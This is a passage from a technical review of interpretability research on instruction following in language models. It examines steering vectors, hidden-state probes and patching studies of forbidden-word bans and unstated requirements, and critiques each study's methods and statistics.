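Their practical tests use ordinary averaged vectors, which only partly align with the directions in the proof. They tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a maths problem. A push at one to five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, and reduced the models' accuracy on other questions less. In one example, a push at the last prompt token led the model to begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. A short push could even affect the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning.

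Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box, while steering did better on refusals and on giving the answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to put maths answers in boxes, so a request for plain text goes against a habit. Coding agents in *Harness-IF* had similar trouble with rules that opposed their defaults. If this explanation holds, steering vectors are most useful for instructions that go against a model's habits.

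One push is enough even though a prompt's effect is uneven across the answer. This may be because the altered token stays in the context, where each later token can draw on it to a different degree depending on its own state, as it would with the words of an instruction. The push may instead change only the first few words, after which the model continues in the same way. The experiments can't show which explanation is correct.

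### Does beating the words show hidden comprehension?

Suppose a model follows an instruction 70% of the time, and 90% of the time when a researcher adds a vector. The comparisons above suggest that the vector may do the same thing as the words, but more consistently. The improvement need not mean that the model had already understood the instruction in the extra 20% of cases and that the vector released that understanding. Heyman and Vandeputte trained their replacements on cases where the words had worked, so a replacement can beat the prompt by reproducing the effect of the prompt's best runs every time, even in cases where the words themselves had a weaker effect.

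A vector also works when the prompt contains no written instruction. In tests of this kind, steered models still used the right format in many answers. This shows that they could produce the format, but not that they had understood a request, since there was none.

The same applies when the prompt contains the request but the model has misread it. Suppose a ban on the word "Paris" lowers its logit by two points when more than three are needed. Subtracting a vector for the word lowers the logit by another two, so the model avoids "Paris". But the subtraction would also lower the logit by two points in a model that had mistaken the ban for part of a quotation, and would sometimes change that model's answer too. We therefore can't tell from the improvement alone whether the model had misread the ban or had understood it but lowered the logit too little.

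To tell failures of understanding from failures to carry out an understood instruction, researchers would need evidence of comprehension from the failed cases themselves. They could ask the model to restate the instruction or judge whether its answer broke it, then check whether steering helps mainly in the cases where the model does so correctly.

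## What do hidden states contain that answers leave out, and does the model know it?

When a model breaks an instruction, its hidden states may show whether it understood, even if its answer doesn't. Probes can often recover a correct answer from the hidden states of a model that then gives a wrong one, and many papers conclude that models know more than their answers show. Most of this research concerns facts and judgements, such as who wrote a book or whether a patient is in danger. Claims that models understand the instructions they break often rest on the same reasoning, so they have the same weaknesses.

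### How the claim developed

The best-known early version of this idea is in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), where Burns and colleagues found directions in hidden states that separated true statements from false ones, without using labels for which were true. In 2023, Li and colleagues made a model's answers more truthful by shifting its hidden states along directions associated with truthfulness as it answered, a method they called inference-time intervention. The same year, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer incorrectly and could still recover the correct answers from the middle layers, according to *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026).

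Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested whether wrong answers can be detected from a model's hidden states. They trained probes on the hidden states at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, the probe's AUC was 0.85 for Mistral 7B and 0.83 for Llama 3 8B, versus 0.75 and 0.79 for the best logit-based scores. A probe trained on one task and tested on another rarely beat the logit-based scores.

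Orgad and colleagues also had each model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model had no preference for the correct answer, but hardly improved where the model was usually right. The hidden states could therefore indicate that an answer was probably correct even though the model seldom gave it.

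However, recognising a bad answer doesn't require knowing the good one, since a model may simply represent that it is guessing. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge as the ability to rank the possible answers to a question. They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one, and the model's knowledge of the fact is

*K* = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher / all pairs

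One test question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although BMW makes an engine with the same code. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Ranking the candidates by how likely Gemma 2 9B was to generate them put only three pairs in the right order, because "BMW" had a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Asking the model whether each candidate was true put five pairs in the right order, and a probe on its hidden states got all eight right.

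Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. On average across three models, *K* was 40% higher for the probe than for the best score based on output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

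The practical benefit was smaller. Letting the probe choose from the 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. The probe had also learned from labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions of the same four kinds, while the model's own scores had no such training, which may explain some of the difference.

### What else a good probe score can mean

Hidden states retain much more of the input than the answer needs. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, gave three models pictures of coloured shapes and asked whether a particular object was present. Probes recovered nearly every property of the scene from the hidden states, including the colours and number of objects that the question never mentioned. We should therefore expect a probe to detect an instruction that is in the prompt, whether or not the model follows it.

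A probe may also compute something that the model hasn't. In *Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026), eight models read text descriptions of engineering sketches, and probes classified each sketch's geometry as loose, fully fixed or over-specified. The probes scored 0.72 to 0.74 on a measure that weights the three categories equally, where guessing gives 0.33. But they scored 0.68 to 0.69 on untrained copies of the same networks with random weights, so almost all of the result came from the input and the probe's own training.

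Researchers can test for several such explanations.

| Why a probe might score well without the model knowing | How to check |
|---|---|
| The probe can fit almost any set of labels | Train it on shuffled labels |
| The words of the input are enough | Train a classifier on the text alone |
| Any network would preserve the information | Use the same network with random weights |
| The probe recognises what group a case belongs to | Compare cases within each group |
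| The probe detects how hard a question is for any model | Use another model's hidden states |

Some probes pass these tests. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to identify which abilities a request calls for. When the wording was misleading, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that saw only the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses both shuffled labels and a text-only classifier, because shuffling alone cannot reveal whether a probe relies on the wording.

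*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a good example of comparing cases within groups. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To check for this, the paper also trains probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position, which preserves that shortcut and removes everything else. In two models, the real probes' AUC was still 0.26 to 0.28 higher on average.

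### A 53-point gap in medical triage

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report one of the largest gaps between a probe and a model's answers. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B whether each of 400 patient cases contained a hazard that needed action. Physicians had judged that 144 did. The model flagged 65 of these, or 45%, while a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the first figure from the second to get a gap of 53 percentage points between what they say the model knows and what it does.

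Basu and colleagues then tried to close the gap in four ways. One used a second model, Steerling-8B, which passes part of its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts that researchers can turn up or down. The other three changed Qwen's hidden states. Two of these added the direction from the average hidden state for missed hazards to the average for detected ones. The paper calls one of these two methods activation patching, although it does not copy a state from another run, as activation patching normally does.

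| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken | Random control: fixed | Random control: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Direction added at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | not reported | not reported |
| Direction added at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
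| Direction added at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not tested | not tested |

Changing the concepts did more harm than good and was no better than changing random ones. Basu and colleagues got their best results by switching the hazard concepts off, so the corrections were probably a side effect of disturbing the model. The sparse autoencoder edit changed no output. Altering a hidden state normally changes at least some wording, so the edit may not have been applied properly, though Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for it.

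Adding a direction worked better at high strength. At a strength of 5, the layer-23 direction fixed ten more cases than it broke, while a random direction broke six more than it fixed. Even the best setting left 60 of the 79 missed hazards undetected.

The 53-point figure compares AUC with the share of hazards flagged, which measure different things, so it is not meaningful. A model that ranked every hazard above every harmless case would have an AUC of 1, but it would still flag no hazards if its threshold for raising an alarm were too high. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly and the model 70%, a difference of 26 points.

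Part of this difference comes from how the researchers scored the model's replies. A program searched them for a list of phrases such as "call your doctor" and "urgent care". The list omitted "contact doctor" and "routine follow-up", which the prompt had suggested as possible actions, so a reply that identified the hazard and used one of these two phrases could count as a miss. With a refined list, the model's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%.

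The cases also came from two sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases, and the rest were real messages from patient encounters. A probe that could only tell the two sources apart would have an AUC of

(132/144)(188/256) + ½[(132/144)(68/256) + (12/144)(188/256)] ≈ 0.83

The first term covers pairs in which the hazard is physician-written and the harmless case is real. The rest covers pairs whose two cases come from the same source, where the probe would perform at chance. Labeling every physician-written case a hazard would classify 80% of the cases correctly, more than the model did.

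Basu and colleagues report the model's answers for each source separately, but the probe's AUC only for both together. We can still calculate a lower limit for each source. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a harmless case, and an AUC of 0.982 means the probe misranked about 660 of them. The physician-written cases alone make up 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs. Even if every mistake were among these, the probe would have ranked 93% of them correctly. The difference in source therefore can't explain most of the result. For the real messages, which include only 12 hazards, the same calculation gives a lower limit of only 71%.

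The wording of the cases is a better explanation. At the first layer that Basu and colleagues measured, where hidden states are still close to the words themselves, the AUC was already 0.96. They averaged the states over all the tokens in the case, so the probe received something like a list of the words in it. Words such as "overdose" may have been enough for the probe to classify the case. Without a text-only classifier for comparison, we can't tell whether the model had judged the case to be dangerous or had only encoded words that a trained probe could use to classify it.

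### Needing a tool and calling one

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tested whether models recognize when they need a tool, such as a calculator. They had four models attempt each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it. Depending on the model, the decision was wrong by this standard for 27% to 54% of 4,000 arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of 817 factual questions.

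Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both worked well on arithmetic, but the probe for need was weaker on factual questions. They then measured the cosine between the two probes' directions, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The directions partly matched in some earlier layers, but they were nearly at right angles at the last token and in the last layers, just before the model calls the tool or answers without it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions.

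One paper concludes that models recognise when they need a tool but fail to act on it. In most of the wrong decisions, a probe of the model's hidden states correctly identified whether a tool was needed, but the model acted differently. Forcing the model to follow the probe reduced wrong decisions on new arithmetic problems from 42% to 9% in Qwen3-8B and from 38% to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B.

The right angle is weaker evidence than it seems. Each of Llama 70B's hidden states contains 8,192 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in size. We should expect a cosine near zero for any two properties that are barely related, and the models' behaviour already shows that need and action were only loosely related. These rates follow from the published counts for arithmetic.

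| | Called the tool when it was needed | Called the tool when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% |

The probe for need may also have learned something other than self-knowledge. The arithmetic problems ranged from 21 + 59 to 867 × 671 and sums of more than 30 numbers, so a problem's length and form are strong clues to whether a small model will get it wrong. A program given only the problem could perhaps predict this too. If Cheng and colleagues had used such a program instead of the probe, they would still have found that most errors arose between recognition and action, even though the recognition would have happened outside the model.

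In a separate test, the models had to say whether they needed the tool before they answered. Their replies predicted actual need poorly, and Llama 3.1 8B said no to every factual question. But the models mostly acted on what they had said. In arithmetic, Qwen3-8B contradicted its own reply only 2% of the time. Since its statements and actions agreed, and both differed from the probe's predictions, it is hard to describe the model as knowing one thing and doing another.

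Cheng and colleagues could change whether the model called the tool by pushing its hidden states along the direction for calling it. This corrected at least 94% of the wrong decisions they tried it on in arithmetic, and 66% to 99% in factual questions. They did not test the direction for needing the tool in this way, so the evidence that the model uses that direction is only correlational.

### A model that always answers yes

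Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a case where a simple error explains most of the gap. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems. Each problem listed premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model was allowed to answer only YES or NO. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half were invalid because of a single change, such as an added "not".

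The model answered YES all 1,200 times, for an accuracy of 50%, but a probe on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 argument structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for every structure, so it could not succeed by memorising those it was trained on.

They then checked how much of this information reached the model's logits. The model answers YES when the margin, its YES logit minus its NO logit, is positive. Ranking the problems by this margin separated valid from invalid conclusions well, with an AUC of 0.887 and no probe or training. But every margin was positive, so the model answered YES to every problem.

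Six made-up problems show how this can happen.

| Is the conclusion valid? | YES logit minus NO logit | Answer if the threshold is 0 | Answer if the threshold is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4.1 | YES | YES |
| Yes | 3.5 | YES | YES |
| No | 3.0 | YES | YES |
| Yes | 2.7 | YES | YES |
| No | 2.2 | YES | NO |
| No | 1.8 | YES | NO |

With a threshold of 0, the model answers YES every time and gets three of the six right. Yet in eight of the nine pairs of valid and invalid conclusions, the valid one has the higher margin, an AUC of 0.89. Raising the threshold to 2.5 gives five correct answers without changing the ranking.

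Villuri and colleagues did the same with the real model. Its average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. They chose a threshold of about 2.9 using 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold so that half the answers were YES worked equally well, and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to 81%. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and left the ranking of the problems largely unchanged.

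The same pattern appeared in other models. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt wording, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the margin's AUC varied much less. Before instruction tuning, the 0.6B model also answered YES almost every time, so the tuning did not create the problem.

Probes added little in larger models. The margin's AUC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.980 for the 8B model, compared with 0.989 for a probe on either. When the models could write freely, the 8B model scored only 85%, below the 4B model's 93%, because 113 of its 1,200 replies broke the instruction about the form of the answer by containing neither YES nor NO. Taking the 8B model's answers from its margins instead, with an adjusted threshold, raised its score to 94%.

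### Three ways to lose an answer

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might carry no information. The model computes its margin as

*m* = *u*·*h*

where *h* is the final hidden state and *u* is a fixed direction, the difference between the output weights for YES and NO. It answers YES when *m* is above zero.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. A valid conclusion produces (1, 3) and an invalid one (−1, 3), so the first number contains the answer. If *u* is (0.5, 1), the margins are 3.5 and 2.5. The valid conclusion has the larger margin, but the model outputs YES for both because the threshold is misplaced. Moving it to 3 corrects the error.

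If *u* is instead (0, 1), both margins are 3, so no threshold can separate them. A probe that reads the first number would still separate them perfectly. The information is in the hidden state, but the readout is misaligned, so the step that produces the answer doesn't use it.

In the last case, the first number is 0 for both conclusions. The two hidden states are identical, so they don't contain the knowledge, and neither a probe nor a new threshold can help.

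| Failure | AUC of the margin | AUC of a probe | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | high | high | a new threshold, or worked examples |
| Misaligned readout | about 0.5 | high | changing the hidden states or the weights |
| Absent knowledge | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | something that adds the missing information |

A real model can have more than one of these problems. In Qwen3-0.6B, the threshold accounts for most of the loss, but the probe's higher AUC (0.964 against 0.887) shows that the readout also misses some information.

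To check that their method doesn't find hidden knowledge everywhere, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended up at a given position. The position alone gave no clue to the answer. With four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, so the 0.6B model had worked out almost nothing. With two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.59 and 0.70, and most of what the model had worked out did not reach its answer.

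The 4B model also failed in a way that none of the three describes. When the permitted answers were "B" for a conclusion that followed and "A" for one that didn't, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt. Given one conclusion that followed and one that didn't, the margin nearly always ranked them the wrong way round, so a new threshold could not help, but swapping the two letters would have. The model seems to have judged the conclusions correctly and misapplied the instruction about which letter to use.

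### When a new threshold isn't enough

Liang and colleagues found a gap between models' hidden states and their answers that a misplaced threshold doesn't explain. They had models name the relation between two shapes in a sketch, such as parallel or tangent, from eight options. Guessing would score 0.125. Probes on the hidden states scored between 0.68 and 0.73, but the models' own answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Mistral 7B gave the same label 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's general preference for certain labels, which is much like moving a threshold, raised the answers' scores only to between 0.14 and 0.38.

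This looks like a misaligned readout, but the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled pairs, while the models answered without any examples. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on 400 pairs, their scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. A probe trained on the same 400 pairs scored 0.61 to 0.63, and a classifier given only the coordinates scored at most 0.48. Pretraining had evidently made the relations easier to extract, although with much more training data the coordinates-only classifier did about as well as the probes. Fine-tuning can change what a model represents as well as how it answers, so the higher scores after fine-tuning don't show that the models already represented the relations.

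Steering was no more reliable here than in the triage study. Liang and colleagues pushed hidden states from the average for unrelated shapes towards the average for parallel ones. The models changed their answer to "parallel" in at most 7% of cases, about as often as after pushes in random directions.

### Do probes find anything private to the model?

If a model knows something about its own abilities, its hidden states should predict its mistakes better than another model's hidden states do. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers trained probes on hidden states from the end of a question to predict whether a given model would answer it correctly. Some probes used that model's own states, and others used the states of a different model reading the same question.

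On the full sets of questions, a model's own hidden states had no reliable advantage over another model's. For mathematics, another model's were just as good. Gemma's own states had a small lead on factual questions, but when another model's states were used to predict either of the other two models, Gemma's usually worked best. Gemma's states therefore probably just represent questions better in general.

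Ashuach and colleagues suspected that their test had missed self-knowledge because the models agreed so often. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a signal that one would fail also predicted failure in the other. They then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes of a model's own states now beat the best outside probe in all nine comparisons, closing about 5% of the gap between that probe's AUC and a perfect one. On mathematics questions, they still had no advantage.

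This makes sense, because which facts a model can recall depends on its own training, while any model can detect that a long multiplication is hard. The test may also exaggerate the advantage, because on questions where the models disagree, any sign of the other model's own success in its hidden states points to the wrong answer.

The result bears on the tool study, whose probe for need also predicted whether a model would get a question wrong. For arithmetic, another model's hidden states might have predicted these errors equally well, and the signal would then reflect the problem rather than the model's awareness of its limits. The same doubt applies to Heo and colleagues' compliance probe.

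### Which claims survive

The best-supported claim is that hidden states can contain a judgement that is not simply present in the wording. Much of the evidence for this disappears when researchers check it. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from their logic problems, a probe's AUC fell only from 0.96 to 0.82, because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible on their own. But for false conclusions that kept all the words of a sentence and only swapped the roles of two things in it, the AUC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them. The model must have combined the premises with the conclusion, even though it always answered YES.

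Gekhman and colleagues' result also holds up fairly well. They compare answers to the same question, so a misplaced threshold would affect all the answers equally and cannot explain why the probe ranks them better. They also asked the model to check each answer, which removed much of the gap in Llama. The remaining doubt is about the probe's extra training, and a probe trained on a different model's hidden states would help settle it.

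Evidence that a probe can detect errors in general is weaker. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, then used ten visible features, such as length and completeness, to predict which were correct. This worked at least as well as probing the hidden states. Their small models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot, so the finding may not extend to the short trivia answers that Orgad and colleagues studied. But it shows why a probe needs to outperform predictions based on the visible text as well as those based on the logits.

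Probe results alone can't show that a model knows something and fails to act on it, because a probe can extract information that the model never uses. A model's explicit statements are better evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the payoffs that models earned in games with what they could have earned by making the best response to their own beliefs. The models earned less whether the researchers read those beliefs from hidden states or took them from explicit statements. When the beliefs come from explicit statements, the gap can't be an artefact of the probe, but it could still arise because the models lack the ability to work out the best move.

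### Knowing a fact and representing an instruction

When a question doesn't give away its answer, a model has to retrieve the answer from its training. If a probe finds that answer in the hidden states, we learn something about what the model has learned. Finding an instruction there tells us much less, because the instruction is already in the prompt.

An instruction is also neither true nor false, so "Do not use the word Paris" gives a probe no correct answer to recover. The probe would instead need to detect whether a particular continuation would break the instruction, which depends on both. This is closer to the logic problems, where the model had to relate a conclusion to its premises, than to recalling a fact.

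The three kinds of failure still apply. In the France example, the ban cuts the lead of "Paris" from three points to one, so the model answers "Paris" with or without the ban. The size of the lead is still enough to tell the two prompts apart. Lowering the logit for "Paris" by two points for both prompts would produce "Paris" without the ban and another answer with it. This failure would be a misplaced threshold, and finding it requires only the logits.

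If the lead were three points in both cases, but a probe could tell from the hidden states that "Paris" was forbidden, the readout would be misaligned. A researcher would have to rule out that the probe was only detecting the words of the ban. One way is to compare "without using the word Paris" with a prompt that contains the same words but forbids something else, such as "without using the word London, name Paris or another capital". A probe that detects what the model may not write should classify "Paris" as forbidden only in the first prompt.

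## Where between reading and answering does an instruction lose its effect?

To obey a ban on the word "Paris", a model has to lower that word's logit somewhere between reading the prompt and writing the answer. Researchers look for the point of failure by comparing compliant and noncompliant runs layer by layer, and by copying hidden states from one run into another. Some of the most detailed of these studies look at forbidden words.

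### How strongly the forbidden word pulls

Rana first measured the tendency a ban has to overcome, which is the probability, *P*₀, that the model's answer starts with the forbidden word when the prompt contains no ban. *P*₀ adds up the probabilities of different spellings, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", and excludes longer words that begin the same way, such as "Parisian".

Each of the 2,500 prompts had one expected answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___". The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered each prompt 16 times with the ban in place. A fitted curve summarises how often it used the forbidden word anyway:

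chance of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76*P*₀)

The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability.

| *P*₀ | −2.95 + 2.76*P*₀ | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.95 | 5% |
| 0.5 | −1.57 | 17% |
| 1 | −0.19 | 45% |

The observed failure rates were 5% for prompts with a *P*₀ below 0.2 and 44% for those at 0.8 or above. Even when the model would very likely have used the word without the ban, it obeyed the ban more than half the time. But prompts with the same *P*₀ had very different failure rates, so the curve predicts averages much better than it predicts individual prompts.

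Every prompt also required a one-word answer. "The city on the Seine" would break that instruction, so in many cases the model had no good answer left. This probably makes bans look less reliable than they are in ordinary writing.

### The last six layers

To find where the runs diverge, Rana took the model's most likely answer to each prompt that included the ban. This answer contained the forbidden word in 624 cases and avoided it in 1,876. Rana then used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state after each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last.

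The forbidden word's probability stayed close to zero up to layer 21, whether or not the model went on to use the word. It rose in layers 22 to 27, the last six of the model's 28. For prompts with a *P*₀ of at least 0.8, the word's first token had these average probabilities at the final layer.

| | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Model avoided the word | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Model used the word | 0.94 | 0.86 |

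The two groups look the same at every layer without the ban, and with it they separate only in the last few. The model may still process the ban for many layers before it affects any particular word, and the logit lens would miss this because it detects only what already resembles an output.

Rana also divided the word's logit into what each part of each layer adds. In the last layer, for the same high-*P*₀ prompts, the feed-forward block raised the logit by 9.7 when the model avoided the word and by 12.4 when the model used it. Attention lowered the logit by 1.2 and 0.8, respectively. The feed-forward blocks therefore account for most of the difference between the two cases. Without the ban, there was hardly any difference.

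The feed-forward blocks' strong push towards "Paris" may be a result of the failure rather than a sign that the blocks override the ban. A feed-forward block responds to the hidden state it receives, so if the ban has barely changed that state, the block will push towards "Paris" much as it would have without a ban. The figures also leave out the logits of the competing words.

As it began its answer, the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. An earlier version of the paper didn't include the successes, and the 90% alone could easily be mistaken for an explanation of the failures. Both figures use attention averaged over all heads, so a few heads could still behave differently when a ban fails.

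Naming the word may also make the model more likely to say it, but this accounts for a minority of failures, and most are cases of weak suppression. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, mainly where the word was unlikely to begin with. Prompts with a *P*₀ below 0.2 produced only 62 failures, in which the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. In 40% of all failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1 but not by enough, and in the remaining third it made little difference.

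Part of the contrast between the groups follows from how Rana defined them. A failure is a run that produces the word, so the word's final probability has to be high in failures and lower in successes. Because the logit lens at the last layer gives the model's output, a gap there was certain. The findings about how early the gap opens and which parts of the model contribute to it are more informative, because the definition doesn't determine them.

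### What the patching tests add

Rana next ran activation patching on 250 prompts, half of them failures. At the point where the answer begins, Rana replaced the hidden state with the one from the run without the ban, one layer at a time. The table shows how much this changed the probability of the forbidden word.

| Layer replaced | In failures | In successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 17 | almost no change | almost no change |
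| 20 to 23 | down by 0.05 to 0.14 | up by 0.01 to 0.06 |
| 24 or 25 | down by 0.14 to 0.15 | up by 0.02 to 0.07 |
| 26 or 27 | down by 0.11 to 0.14 | up by 0.24 to 0.38 |

The largest rise, 0.38 at layer 27, is the least informative because layer 27 is the last layer. Replacing the state there gives the answer from the run without the ban, so the rise is the ban's total effect in these successes. Any model would show such an effect at its last layer.

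After the replacement at layer 24 or 25, the hidden state at that position contained no trace of the ban, yet the word's probability rose by at most 0.07. Layers 26 and 27 must have restored at least 0.31 of the 0.38 suppression. Feed-forward blocks take no input from other positions, so information about the ban could have reached these two layers only through attention. In successful runs, attention in the last two layers can therefore bring in most of the suppression by itself. Copying only a single layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10, presumably because more than one layer brings in the same information.

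In the failures, the replacement made the forbidden word less likely. The ban had raised the word's probability in this sample, and nearly all of that increase was already present by layer 24. So the harmful effect of naming the word seems to reach the answer before the suppression does. But the sample exaggerates this effect, because Rana drew equal numbers of prompts from each range of *P*₀. Of the 624 failures, 438 had a *P*₀ of at least 0.8, and in that range the ban lowers the word's probability on average even when it fails.

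These tests show where suppression arises when it works, but only in one model and for one-word answers. To explain why it doesn't arise in failed runs, researchers would need to strengthen late attention or weaken the feed-forward push in one of those runs and see whether the word disappears. Methods that boost attention to the instruction improve compliance, but their original studies did not include these prompts.

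### A requirement that nobody states

In a puzzle that circulated widely in 2026, the user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks the model whether to walk or drive. Most leading models said to walk, although the car has to be there. The prompt doesn't state this requirement, so the model has to infer it before applying it.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested 14 models on 100 scenarios of this kind. Each scenario had a version in which the requirement no longer applied, for example because the user only wanted to buy a voucher at the car wash. Another version stated the requirement outright, and a third added an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

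A model can do well on the original scenarios by always choosing the more cautious option. Claude Opus 4.6 got 89% of the original scenarios right, but only 60% of the scenarios where the requirement didn't apply. Seven of the 14 models scored more than 10 percentage points higher on the original scenarios. Two showed the opposite pattern, including gpt-oss-120b, which scored 69% on the original scenarios and 87% on the others.

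Stating the requirement raised every model's accuracy on the original scenarios. The gains Li and colleagues report look larger than they are because they use the version with the irrelevant sentence as the baseline, and that sentence lowered accuracy in all 14 models. They report a gain of 29 points for Llama 4, but it gained only 13 over the original prompt.

To find where the requirement gets lost, Li and colleagues applied four tests to two open models.

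| Test | What it measures | Pass mark | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Probe's accuracy at telling whether the requirement applies | 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry | Difference in the probe's accuracy between the two kinds of prompt | at most 5 points | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Routing | Correlation between the probe's score and the correct answer's lead | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
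| Repair | Change in that lead after patching | more than 1 nat | +6.38 | −0.07 |

For the repair test, Li and colleagues ran the version that states the requirement, took the hidden state of its last token, and copied it into the original version. In Qwen3-14B, this increased the correct answer's logit lead over the tempting answer from 1.4 to 7.8, or from odds of about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. It had no effect in gpt-oss-20b. The researchers conclude that both models represent the requirement but fail at routing, meaning that the information doesn't reach the decision.

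### Do the four tests show this?

The knowledge test may measure wording. Removing a requirement means rewriting the scenario, and a probe can learn which phrases such rewriting tends to leave behind. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe was already 82% accurate at layer 2 and reached its best score at layer 7, which is early for an inference about cars and car washes. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy climbed more gradually, from 60% at the start to 82% at layer 5 and 94.5% at layer 27, so that model may be making an inference across its layers. A classifier trained on the text alone would help separate the two explanations, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

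The symmetry test adds little, and the paper describes it inconsistently. At one point the test involves training a probe on only one kind of prompt, which would leave the probe nothing to tell apart. Symmetry most likely means that the probe makes about as many mistakes on one kind of prompt as on the other, which doesn't show whether the model applies what it knows evenly.

A more serious problem is that the routing test correlates the probe's score with the correct answer's lead. The correct answer apparently differs between the two versions of a scenario, since its average lead is positive in both. A model that used the requirement perfectly would put "drive" ahead when the car has to be there and "walk" ahead when it doesn't. The correct answer would lead in both versions, but the probe's score would be high in one and low in the other, so the correlation could be close to zero even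 though the model had used the requirement correctly.

The numbers also fit the conclusion badly. Li and colleagues write that both models stay below 0.30 at every layer, but gpt-oss-20b reaches 0.302. More importantly, gpt-oss-20b has the higher routing score even though patching had no effect on that model. If the score measured how well the information reaches the decision, we would expect gpt-oss-20b to have the lower score.

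The repair test does intervene on the model's internal state, but the state it copies in comes from a prompt that explicitly gives the requirement the model was supposed to infer. That wording alone raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 76% to 94%. The patch shows that the wording's effect has reached the last token by layer 27 and can change the answer from there. It doesn't show that Qwen had inferred the requirement from the original scenario and failed to use it. Showing that would require copying the state from a prompt that never mentions the requirement.

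The patch seems to carry more than a ready-made answer. Copying the same state into the version where the requirement didn't apply reduced the correct answer's lead by only 0.84, so later layers must still have used the rest of the prompt. Li and colleagues mention another control that copies states between unrelated scenarios, but report no results from it.

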